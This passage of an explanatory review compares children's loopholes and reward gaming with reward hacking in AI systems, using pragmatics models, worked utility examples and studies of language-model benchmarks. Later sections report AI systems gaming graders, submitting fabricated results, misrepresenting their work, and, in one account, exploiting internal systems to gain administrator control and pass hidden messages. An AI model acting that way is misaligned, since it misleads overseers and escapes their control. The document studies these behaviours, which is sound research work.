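Much of the apparent conflict depends on what researchers compare loopholes with. In Parece and colleagues' neutral stories, the same ratings of loopholes look harsh if compared only with the ratings of compliance, and lenient if compared only with those of refusal.

People's judgments also depend on the question they are asked. When a legal study finds that people follow the letter of a rule and a psychological study finds that they blame those who do, the reason may be that participants in the first judged whether someone broke a rule, while those in the second judged whether someone did wrong.

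Higher stakes raise the penalty for both refusals and loopholes, as the examples of the children with the dog and the popcorn show. The moral stories suggest that higher stakes can also make the penalty for a loophole nearly as severe as the penalty for a refusal.

These results suggest that a loophole should work best when the request is minor and the alternative is open defiance. Ullman's son used his loophole in roughly this situation, since only screen time was at stake.

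The small size of the reduction is more surprising. If a loophole avoids only about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusing would cause, many people would do better to comply, unless they badly want what they would have to give up. This may partly explain why people don't exploit most gaps in everyday requests. It also means the social penalty could restrain a language model only if the model predicted that a loophole would annoy its users nearly as much as a refusal, and if that annoyance affected its choice of response. None of these studies measured how people would react to a machine.

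### Punishment beyond ratings

Nearly all of this evidence is what people said about made-up stories. The fines for Susan were in dollars, but nobody had to pay them. None of these experiments let people punish someone who had used a loophole against them.

The nearest evidence from real interactions comes from an online negotiation that Rogers and colleagues ran. Some buyers lost a deal because they paltered, but the sellers hadn't yet learned the truth, so this wasn't a punishment for being caught.

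People who want to punish someone for following only the letter of a rule may be able to use a different rule to do it. Wylie studied rules that people often break and seldom enforce, so a punisher can invoke them at will. In one experiment, players enforced such a rule more often against partners who had been selfish, although the rule did not forbid selfishness. The students who judged the blind man more strictly because he was cruel to his dog did something similar.

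The punisher in such a case does almost the reverse of what a loophole user does, using the letter of one rule to punish conduct that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a father who can't fault his son for putting the tablet down may instead punish him for having his shoes on the sofa.

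## A mathematical model of choosing a loophole

Researchers have proposed that children use loopholes because they keep most of what they want and expect less trouble than they would get for refusing. In *Ambivalence by design*, Qian, Bridgers and colleagues (2024) turned that explanation into a mathematical model for working out when a loophole should be worthwhile. Their work builds on the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which describes how people infer what a speaker means.

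### What "some" means

In the RSA model, a listener interprets words by asking why the speaker chose them, and a speaker chooses words by considering how a listener would interpret them. This reasoning could continue forever, so it starts from an imaginary listener who takes everything literally. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model's three steps.

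Suppose a friend who watched John eat says, "John ate some of the pizza." John ate either part of it or all of it, and the friend could have said "some" or "all". If John ate the whole pizza, "some" is still literally true.

**The literal listener** rules out whatever the words make false:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

Here u is what the speaker said and s is a possible state of the world. P(s) is how likely the listener thought that state was beforehand, and T(u, s) is 1 if the words are true in that state and 0 if they aren't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so you work out the right-hand side for each state and scale the results to add up to 1. If "part" and "all" seemed equally likely at first, they still do after the literal listener hears "some".

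**The speaker** prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the truth:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the cost of saying something, such as the effort of a long sentence, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. If α is 1 and C(u) is 0 for every phrase, the exponential and the logarithm cancel out, so the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give to the truth after hearing it. If John ate everything, "all" would make the literal listener certain of that, while "some" would leave the probability at one half. The speaker therefore says "all" twice as often as "some".

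**The pragmatic listener** works backwards from the speaker's choice:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

A speaker who knew that John had eaten only part of the pizza would always say "some", because "all" would be false, while one who knew he had eaten all of it would say "some" only a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore thinks John is three times as likely to have eaten part of the pizza as all of it.

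| | John ate part | John ate all |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on hearing "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

This is the implicature from "some" to "not all", expressed as a probability. It gets stronger if the speaker chooses words more carefully. With α at 4, the pragmatic listener is about 94 per cent sure that John left some pizza.

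The same arithmetic works for requests if s stands for what the speaker wants. When the father in the earlier example says there will be no dessert "until you eat some beans", he might want his child to eat a decent helping or just a couple. If he wanted only a couple, he could have said "a couple of beans". He didn't, so the child should think a decent helping is three times as likely as a couple. A child who already knew that fathers want a decent helping nine times out of ten would be about 96 per cent sure that this father does too.

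What the speaker knows also matters. Scontras and colleagues describe research by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, who found that people are less likely to infer "not all" when the speaker has seen only part of the situation. A friend who had seen only John's plate, covered in crumbs, might say "some" because they didn't know whether any pizza was left in the box. The same should apply to requests passed on by someone else. If a babysitter says "Your dad wants you to eat some beans" and doesn't know how many he had in mind, the child can learn less from the word "some" and has a better excuse for eating two.

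### Why a cooperative listener never uses a loophole

A child who reasoned like the pragmatic listener would conclude that the father probably wanted them to eat a decent helping. If the child were also purely cooperative, they would do so. In the standard RSA model, the speaker does well if the listener infers the intended meaning, and the listener has no other aim. The model therefore can't describe a listener who understands the request but wants something else.

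A cooperative child could still eat two beans by mistake, since the model assigns some probability to "a couple". But a child who loves beans would be just as likely to make that mistake as one who hates them. If the children who hate beans eat two much more often, the model has to include what the children want.

Researchers had already added other goals for the speaker. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the speaker balances giving accurate information against making the listener feel good. A single parameter sets the balance, from caring only about being informative to caring only about conveying something pleasant. In an example from Scontras and colleagues, a speaker who cares about both might call a friend's ugly haircut "an interesting look". A model that explains loopholes must give the listener competing goals too.

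In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues sketched how a listener might choose a loophole. The listener first uses Rational Speech Act (RSA) reasoning to infer what the speaker wants, then plans how to do it. If the plan looks bad for the listener, the listener starts a "loophole search", returning to the other possible meanings and giving more weight to the useful ones. The listener can then suppose that the speaker meant one of these and act on it.

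That sketch suggests several reasons a young child might not use a loophole. The child might not notice that the request conflicts with their own wishes, might not think of another meaning, might be unable to act on a meaning they don't believe was intended, or might have trouble planning with another person's goals in mind.

### What the listener weighs up

In the model that Qian and colleagues published, a listener considers their own interests, the speaker's interests and the social penalty they expect for being uncooperative. This is a simplified version for a parent and child:

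Total(a) = V_child(a) + w × V_parent(a) − k × P(uncooperative | a)

Here, a is something the child could do, V_child is how much the child would like the result, V_parent is how much the parent would like it, and w is how much the child cares about what the parent wants. The last term is the penalty, which is k times the probability that someone who saw the act would think the child was uncooperative, where k is how bad it would be if people were certain of this.

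To estimate that probability, the child imagines a naive observer, who assumes that the child is naive too. The observer thinks there are only two kinds of children. Cooperative children try to do what they think the parent wants, though they sometimes misunderstand. Uncooperative children mostly do as they please. The observer doesn't consider that a child might understand a request and pretend not to.

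The observer uses Bayes' rule, which compares how often each kind of child would do a given thing:

P(uncooperative | a) = P(a | uncooperative) × P(uncooperative) ÷ P(a)

P(a) is how often children, cooperative or not, would do act a. An act that cooperative children often do by mistake is weak evidence that a child is uncooperative. Plausible deniability can therefore be calculated, since it depends on how common the innocent mistake is.

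### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate the simplified version. A parent says "Put the tablet down," and the child can stop watching, lay the tablet on the table but keep watching, or openly refuse. The child values these outcomes at 0, 8 and 10. The parent values them at 10, 2 and 0, and the child gives the parent's values a weight of 0.3. The penalty is 10 times the probability of seeming uncooperative. Before seeing what the child does, the observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the child is uncooperative.

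| Chance of doing each thing | Stop watching | Lay it down and keep watching | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative younger child | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Cooperative older child | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Uncooperative child of either age | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

We can imagine 1,000 younger children, of whom 800 are cooperative and 200 are not. When told to put the tablet down, 160 of the cooperative children misunderstand, lay it on the table and keep watching. So do 40 of the uncooperative ones. An observer who sees a child do this should therefore think there is a 40 in 200, or 20 per cent, chance that the child is uncooperative. The observer thought the same beforehand, so the loophole doesn't damage the child's reputation. Refusing damages it a lot, because 140 of the 148 children who refuse are uncooperative.

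Among 1,000 older children, only 16 cooperative children misunderstand, lay the tablet down and keep watching. As before, 40 uncooperative children also lay it down and keep watching, so the chance that a child who does this is uncooperative rises to 40 in 56, or about 71 per cent.

| | Own value | Parent's value × 0.3 | Penalty, younger | Total, younger | Penalty, older | Total, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
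| Stop watching | 0 | 3.0 | 0.31 | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Lay it down and keep watching | 8 | 0.6 | 2.00 | **6.60** | 7.14 | 1.46 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 9.46 | 0.54 | 9.46 | 0.54 |

The younger child does best by using the loophole, and the older child does best by complying. They want the same things and care equally about their parent, and differ only in that people expect an older child to understand. This matches one explanation for why loophole use declines with age, which is that parents stop believing the excuse. With these numbers, the loophole is the best choice if at least about 3.5 per cent of cooperative children would honestly misunderstand.

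The example may also suggest why very young children don't use loopholes, even though adults would most readily believe that they had misunderstood. A three-year-old who doesn't think of the second meaning can only comply or refuse, and complying gives the higher total. Loopholes would then be most common after children learn to find them and while adults still believe that they could be confused.

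A loophole is the best choice only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. If being thought uncooperative hardly matters, the child may as well refuse, and if it matters enough, even a small risk of it isn't worth taking. The loophole is best for the younger child when k is between about 2 and 33, but for the older child only when k is between about 6 and 8. An older child would refuse if their parents were fairly relaxed and comply if they were strict.

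Older children might still use loopholes if they wanted something badly enough. Suppose the older child valued the loophole at 12 and refusing at 14, perhaps because the video was nearly over. The loophole would then have the highest total, at about 5.5, compared with about 4.5 for refusing and 2.7 for complying.

The loophole would still be the better choice if the younger child had a bad reputation. If the observer started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the child was uncooperative, the total for the loophole would fall to 3.6. The total for complying would also fall, to about 1.9, because the observer would remain a little suspicious even of a child who did as they were told. Unlike the naive observer, a real parent who had seen many loopholes might start to watch for them.

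People also don't always choose the act with the highest total. The RSA model's speaker usually picks the best words but sometimes picks others, and the same formula can describe the child's choice. If the probability of each act is proportional to the exponential of its total, the younger child uses the loophole about 98 per cent of the time. The older child complies 72 per cent of the time, uses the loophole 20 per cent and refuses 8 per cent. So the simplified version predicts that loopholes become less common as children grow up but don't disappear.

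In their experimental ratings, both children and adults expected a loophole to avoid only about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusing would bring. That is closer to the older child's penalties in the example, where a loophole avoids 25 per cent of the extra penalty, than to the younger child's, where it avoids about 82 per cent. If real penalties are like those in the ratings, children must want what they get from a loophole quite badly, or care less about what their parents want than the example assumes.

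### Testing the model against simpler ones

Qian and colleagues found that their model reproduced the main patterns in earlier data and that its numerical predictions were consistent with new studies of 265 people. This is encouraging, but a good fit is much more informative if simpler models fit worse. In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues planned to compare people's behavior with versions of the model missing one or more parts.

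The worked example shows what such comparisons can reveal.

| Version of the example | Younger child's best choice | Older child's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | Loophole | Comply |
| No social penalty | Refuse | Refuse |
| No concern for the parent's wishes | Loophole | Loophole, by a small margin |
| No wishes of the child's own | Comply | Comply |
| Child wants what the parent wants | Comply | Comply |

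If there is no penalty for refusing, neither child has any use for a loophole, since refusing lets them keep more of what they want. They also have no reason to avoid complying when goals don't conflict. This agrees with the finding that people expect loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing has consequences.

It is harder to show that the child's concern for the parent is necessary. Without it, the older child stops complying, but doubling the penalty would make them comply again. A parent can't tell from one choice whether an obedient child is kind or worried about getting into trouble. A researcher could find out by making sure that nobody would ever know what the child did. With no penalty to fear, the worried child would keep watching, while a child who cared enough about the parent's wishes would still stop.

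In Choi and colleagues' gold-ring test, the language models that handed over a single ring behaved as if there were little or no social penalty. But without any penalty, they should have refused and kept every ring. They probably handed one over because the researchers had also told them to comply with the user. That instruction discouraged them from refusing, as a parent's anger discourages a child, even if the user's opinion of them had no effect on their choice.

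### Protection when nobody is in doubt

In the model, a loophole reduces the penalty because the observer can't be sure what the child was thinking. Accounts of indirect language often rely on uncertainty too. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, consider a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. A hint lets a corrupt officer accept the bribe and an honest one ignore it. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* discusses a "loophole theory", in which speakers stay vague so that they can take back what they meant if challenged. Unlike a child who finds a loophole in a parent's words, these speakers create one in their own.

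Sam Berstler, a philosopher at MIT, argues in *Non-Epistemic Deniability* that people can have deniability even when everyone knows what they did. In one example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael during a faculty meeting and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of breaking the confidentiality rules. She means that Michael has broken them, and everyone in the room may know it. But Michael still can't respond as he could if she had accused him openly.

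Berstler is partly replying to the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, who think deniability always depends on what the audience knows. On their view, a denial works as long as it leaves the listener without enough justification to act, even if it isn't believable. A listener may therefore find a denial ridiculous and still not quite know that it is false. Berstler accepts that this happens, but thinks social rules can protect a speaker too.

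One kind of rule divides a group's communication into an official track and an unofficial one. People have to be polite on the official track, but they can use hints and tone of voice to be quite nasty on the unofficial one. Nobody may bring an insult from the unofficial track into the official one. If Michael says he is hurt that Lucy would accuse him, he breaks this rule, although he may insult her back in the same indirect way. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler compares such exchanges to proxy battles in the Cold War, because they let people fight without escalating the conflict.

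Open secrets can protect a speaker in a different way. Suppose everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may acknowledge it. When Mark asks how colleagues could get on better, Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer "extracurricular activities". The rule against acknowledging the affair, which usually protects Mark, now protects Alejandro, because Mark can't complain about the remark without showing that he understood it and therefore knew what everyone was thinking.

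The clearest example comes from US perjury law, which, as Berstler explains, covers false statements but generally not false implicatures. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1973, a witness named Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. Even proof that he meant to suggest this would not have been enough to convict him of perjury.

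Berstler writes about what people say, but the argument can be extended to loopholes. Imagine that Ullman's son lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching while his grandmother is in the room. Both she and his father know what he is doing. But if the family thinks it is unfair to punish a child who has done what he was told, she might say, "Well, you said to put it down, and he did." A rule about what counts as disobedience would protect the boy, even though nobody believed he was confused.

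Deniability in this sense isn't the only thing that can stop a parent from punishing a child. The father might be too tired to argue, for example. Berstler, like Dinges and Zakkou, separates deniability from cases in which responding isn't worth the effort. A tired father would be just as likely to let an open refusal go, so tiredness can't explain why a loophole brings less trouble than refusing. A family rule could explain this only if it treated loopholes and refusals differently.

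### How the model could include social rules

Qian and colleagues could reply that they meant the observer in their model to be imaginary and naive, not the parent. This observer thinks the child might be confused, even if the real father knows the child understood. A child who uses the observer's judgment to predict the penalty would therefore expect some leniency even from a father who had no doubt.

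This would account for the boy and his grandmother, but it doesn't explain why a father who knows the truth would limit himself to what a naive stranger could conclude. Berstler's social rules could supply the reason, because they require people to respond to the official version of events. A second problem is that the protection would never end, because the naive observer would never learn that the child understood. Bridgers and colleagues expect people to be less generous once both sides know this.

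Another option is to base the penalty on the parent's real belief instead of the observer's, and to add a term for how much of the full penalty social rules allow. In the worked example, a father who was certain that his son was being uncooperative would impose the full penalty of 10, and the total for the loophole would fall to −1.4. But if his family's rules allowed only three-tenths of that penalty for an action that fits his words, the total would be 5.6, and the loophole would again be the best choice.

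*Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on RSA, does something similar for speech. It adds a term that is 1 if the rules of a particular kind of speech act allow someone to say something in a given situation, and 0 if they don't. This term can override whether the words are literally true. A similar term for what a parent may punish would be easy to add to the loophole model but hard to measure separately, and a researcher who could set it to any value could make the model fit almost any pattern of leniency.

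Doubt probably explains only part of the leniency, as Parece and colleagues' example of the teenager with the headphones suggests. In 2024, Qian, Parece and Ullman presented research whose title states that people expect a greater reduction in punishment than "naive plausible deniability" predicts. The extra leniency could come from social rules, from the humor of a loophole, or from the other person sometimes getting part of what they wanted.

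An experiment could separate the effect of doubt about whether a child understood a request from the effect of social rules by having the child admit that he understood. In one version of a story, a boy lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching. In another, he does the same after his father overhears him tell his sister, "He means stop watching, but he only said to put it down." If doubt protects the boy, he should get into about as much trouble in the second version as he would for refusing. If he still gets into less, something else must be protecting him. The researchers could then vary whether the family believes that children should be punished only for disobeying what a parent actually said. They would need to keep the joke and the amount of screen time the same in every version so that neither could explain the difference.

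## Gaming a reward compared with gaming an instruction

In most of the experiments described so far, children exploited the wording of a request, whereas most AI systems that game their tasks do so to increase a score. If these are different activities, the comparison is weaker than the same-cause view implies. But children also game rewards, such as treats from a parent.

### Chocolate frogs and training pants

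In *An Economist's Guide to Potty Training*, the economist Joshua Gans describes rewarding his eldest child with sweets for using the toilet. She worked out that something would happen if she sat there long enough, so she sat for hours. Once she had more control, she held back and turned one visit into two or three, which tripled her supply of chocolate frogs. Later her parents also gave her a treat whenever her younger brother used the toilet, but they stopped when they found her, at four, giving him lots of water.

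When she was 11, she appeared with her father on the economics podcast Planet Money, in *Allowance, Taxes And Potty Training* (2010). Ferlazzo (2012), in *toilet training incentives merit pay*, quotes her explanation that "the more that goes in, the more comes out."

Her brother earned points for dry nights. His training pants had pictures that disappeared when wet, so his parents checked the pictures each morning. After a perfect week, they found five wet pairs in his bin. He had been getting up and putting on new ones. They told him he had to be wearing the same pair in the morning that he wore to bed. He then took the pants off in bed and wet the bed instead.

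These stories come from one family, so they can't show how often children do this, but they suggest that gaming a reward can take less understanding than using a loophole. Gans saw nothing malicious in what the boy did, and thought he took the rule to be that he should produce pants with pictures on them. If so, he honestly misunderstood it. His sister clearly planned ahead, although her explanation came seven years later and may have become tidier. She was younger than most children are when they start using loopholes. That would make sense if children game rewards earlier than they use loopholes, since they only have to notice what brings the treat and don't need to find a second meaning in anyone's words.

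A parent could avoid the problem by rewarding only what they judge to be good behavior, so that the reward depends on the spirit of the rule. Gans considered this but thought that children, like employees, would doubt that anyone would keep such a vague promise.

### Sweeping the same floor

In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the writer Brian Christian tells a similar story about the young daughter of his friend and collaborator, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. She swept up some dirt with a toy brush and pan and put it in the trash, and Griffiths praised her sweeping. She promptly tipped the trash back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up and be praised again.

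In Christian's account, Griffiths had only praised his daughter and hadn't set a rule, so she had no wording to exploit. She may not have known that he cared about the floor and didn't just like watching her sweep.

An example with invented numbers shows why she would keep going. Suppose a child gets a sticker, worth 1 to her, every time she sweeps. The effort of sweeping takes 0.2 off her total, the effort of spilling takes off 0.1, and there is one real mess a day. If she sweeps up only that mess, she comes out 0.8 ahead. Each extra round of spilling and sweeping adds 0.7, so nine extra rounds bring her total to 7.1, though the floor is no cleaner than if she had swept once.

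Her father could instead give her one sticker a day if the floor is clean at bedtime.

| What she does | Total if paid per sweep | Total if paid for a clean floor at bedtime | Floor at bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Dirty |
| Sweeps up the real mess | 0.8 | **0.8** | Clean |
| Sweeps it up, then spills and sweeps nine more times | **7.1** | −1.9 | Clean |

He could also offer less attractive stickers, since extra spills are worthwhile only if a sticker is worth more than 0.3 to her. But a sticker has to be worth more than 0.2 or she won't sweep at all, which leaves him a narrow range. Taking away a sticker for every spill she causes would work better, because each extra round would then leave her 0.3 worse off.

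AI researchers have made the same mistake as the father. Christian describes a Danish team in the 1990s that trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and gave it points for getting closer. The program learned to ride in circles as fast as possible. It earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the destination and lost none on the other half. If the team had subtracted points for moving away, a full circle would have earned nothing.

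Christian advises rewarding the state of the world rather than the agent's actions, for example by praising the clean floor rather than the sweeping. However, Gans rewarded a state, dry training pants, and his son produced it. The child with the stickers could likewise push the mess under the rug, because her father wants a clean floor but can reward only one that looks clean to him. If hiding the mess took only 0.1 in effort, she would come out 0.9 ahead, more than she would gain by sweeping honestly.

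### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy is hackable if raising its expected value can lower the expected value of what people really want. More exactly, there must be two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average total reward. Switching from π to π′ would raise the score but make things worse.

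The stickers meet this definition because the child could spill once more at the end and leave the mess there. She would then have ten stickers and a dirty floor, while an honest sweeper would have one sticker and a clean floor. The nine extra spills aren't enough to meet it, since they do the father no harm if he cares only about the floor at bedtime. A sensible child wouldn't make the last spill, which takes effort and earns nothing, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward can be hackable without anyone hacking it.

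The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms. It ignores the kitchen, but any change that raises the robot's score leaves at least as many rooms clean.

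That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A steady robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 1 and gives the owner 2 clean rooms a day. An erratic robot that cleans the whole house on 60 per cent of days and does nothing on the others averages a higher score, 1.2, but only 1.8 clean rooms a day.

The same argument works for almost any proxy. It starts with one policy that is best by both the proxy and the true reward, and another that is worst by both. (If no such policies exist, the proxy is already hackable.) A robot can mix the two, following the best policy some percentage of the time and the worst policy the rest. For any other policy, one percentage gives the same proxy score and one gives the same true reward. For the steady robot, these are 50 and 67 per cent. Whenever they differ, a percentage in between does better than that policy on one measure and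 worse on the other, as the erratic robot does at 60 per cent.

A proxy can therefore be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score, in which case the robot learns nothing from it. Safe proxies are easier to find when the robot has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always at least one safe proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking.

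They also call their definition "arguably too strict." *Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises another difficulty. A designer who rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted would get terrible results, but nobody would call that reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Their definition covers only proxies that tend to rise and fall with the true reward under some ordinary policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the ordinary one. By this definition, the stickers are safe if the father cares only whether the floor is clean at bedtime, because even a child who collects as many as possible finishes by sweeping, but they are hackable if he minds having crumbs underfoot all afternoon.

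Neither definition depends on what the agent knows. Both can apply to the boat in the lagoon, to a boy who has misunderstood what his training pants are for, and to a girl who knows what she is doing. Psychologists would count only the girl as using a loophole.

The same mathematics applies to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The reward depends on how many answers the checker accepts, correct or hacked. Suppose 60 answers in 100 are correct and 5 are hacked at first, and 55 are correct and 25 are hacked after more training. The share accepted rises from 65 to 80 per cent, although the model gets fewer answers right.

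### Whether more capable systems game more

In 2022, more capable agents seemed more likely to game their rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in a video game and in simulations of traffic, a Covid outbreak and blood sugar control. For five of the nine, training on the proxy led to a poor true reward, and for four of those the drop came suddenly as the agents became more capable. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the designers rewarded average speed when they wanted short journeys. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

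Those agents, like the boat, learned only from a score. The evidence for language models is mixed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways but not clearly more often.

On the impossible programming tasks that Zhong and colleagues built, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Coding agents worked on 30 large projects, such as writing a database or an operating system, and could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests.

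Zhao and colleagues treat that gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of the gap clearly came from reward hacking, since one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But a weak model could also fail the hidden tests without gaming anything, because it can't build a large program whose parts work together.

The two trends may be compatible. The impossible tasks had no honest solution, so greater ability could only help a model cheat or recognize that it should stop. The large projects could be solved honestly, and stronger models were better at doing so. A model that can do the work has less reason to fake it, as a child who finds sweeping easy has less reason to hide the dirt under a rug.

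*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Thaman gave 13 models, since overtaken by newer ones, tasks that they could either do honestly or get through with a shortcut. Harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models gamed the harder versions more often. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2 per cent, although a rise that small in a single model could be chance. If this pattern holds, a stronger model will game a given task less but may start again when given harder work.

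Ability can't explain the difference between those two models, because they completed almost the same share of the standard tasks (88.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 87.9 per cent for o3). Thaman points to their training. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason at length gamed more than models trained with a broader mix of aims. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero, which had far more reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for V3. Other parts of their training also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

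Studies that compare models of different sizes don't settle the question either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed less, but the largest still gamed 11.9 per cent of the time under the best conditions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible gaming appeared only above a certain size, once models could predict what the evaluator would accept. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that how much a model gamed in one setting did not predict how much it gamed in another.

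The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. The same caution applies to the lower rates of gaming in the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### Searching and reasoning

Reinforcement learning can produce an exploit that no person or model thought of. Rogero describes a harmless case from OpenAI, which wanted to give its models a "Nerdy" personality and trained them with a reward model, a program that scores outputs. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so training produced models that kept bringing up goblins, though no model had to work out that this raised its score.

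A child usually finds a loophole in one step. Ullman's son discovered that he could lay the tablet on the table without needing thousands of attempts, presumably because he thought of a second meaning of the instruction and had some idea of how his father would react. But children can also learn by trying things. Gans's daughter seems to have discovered by sitting and waiting that frogs would eventually come, whereas giving her brother water took reasoning.

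One way to tell the two apart is to announce a new rule. If a father says at breakfast that he will now give stickers for a clean floor at bedtime, a child who reasons about rewards should stop spilling that day. A simple agent trained to sweep for points would keep spilling, because it can't understand the announcement. It would stop only after more training in which spilling earned no points.

| | Agent trained on a score alone | Child using a loophole | Language model that reasons before acting |
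|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the gap | Many attempts, with training reinforcing whatever scores well | Usually by thinking of another meaning | By examining the task, after training that reinforced high scores |
| Does it need to know the intent? | No | Yes | No, though it often does |
| Can a new instruction change its behavior at once? | No | Yes | Yes, though not reliably |
| Does it expect a reaction from a person? | No | Usually | Unclear |

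Language models of this kind partly resemble the child and partly resemble the boat. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and inferred that it never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file along with invented results. It found this exploit in a single attempt, by reasoning about what the checker would accept.

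But its readiness to look for an exploit probably came from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across the pairs, it roughly quadrupled on coding tasks but rose by 43 per cent on other tasks. All the models had trained on coding problems, so they may have learned to game there and then done the same on other tasks. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

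Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers told o3 what users and developers wanted and what the grader preferred, then tested it on cases where these conflicted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favored the grader. Similar training for a child would be years of getting treats from parents for anything that looked like a finished chore. The child would still have to think to find each new shortcut, but the treats would have taught the child to look for one.

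Language models can game a task without planning to. *why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign in their reasoning that they intend to deceive. Models that cheat more on long tasks are also more likely to make up answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The article treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff. If so, some behavior that looks like clever use of a loophole may be closer to a habit.

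### Restraint, age and ability

The child with the stickers would also have to consider her father's patience. Each extra round still earns her 0.7, but suppose his annoyance takes away 0.2 for the first extra spill, 0.4 for the second, 0.6 for the third and so on. She stops after three because a fourth would take away 0.8, which is more than she would earn. If he never got annoyed, she would continue until bedtime.

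An agent trained only on a score has no such reason to stop, and a language model has one only if training has made it act on how it expects people to react. Thaman found that models wrote out a rationale in 72 per cent of the exploits for which their reasoning was visible. The typical examples are about saving time and effort and don't mention how anyone would react.

Parents also tend to notice quickly. Griffiths could see the trash go back on the floor, and Gans changed the rule when he found the wet pants, though his son then found another way around it. OpenAI was much slower to notice a similar problem in 2026. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, before a crash revealed this. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training, but the models found a new way to communicate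 within days. They later attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several others, apparently to cheat on their tests.

This is one reason to be careful about comparing a capable model to an older child. By age seven, children have usually become better at finding loopholes, but they have also become better at doing their chores honestly and have lived for years with people who get annoyed when they exploit loopholes. A model may become much better at finding exploits without gaining comparable restraint.

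Age is only a rough guide even for children. Gans describes his daughter as highly strategic, while his son hardly had "a self-interested bone in his body" and was happy to sit on the potty if someone read him a book. A model's training and how hard the honest solution is for it are better guides to whether it will game a task than the age of child it resembles.

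## What reduces gaming in children and in AI systems

To discourage loopholes, a parent can word requests more carefully, punish the child, explain what a request is for, or let the child do openly what they had been using the loophole to do. AI developers have a version of each remedy. Researchers have measured how some of these affect models' behavior, but the closest studies of children measured obedience, values or lying rather than loopholes.

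A remedy that reduces gaming in both children and AI systems may work for different reasons in each. Success with children is a good reason to try a remedy on a model only if it acts on a cause of gaming that children and models share.

### Closing the wording

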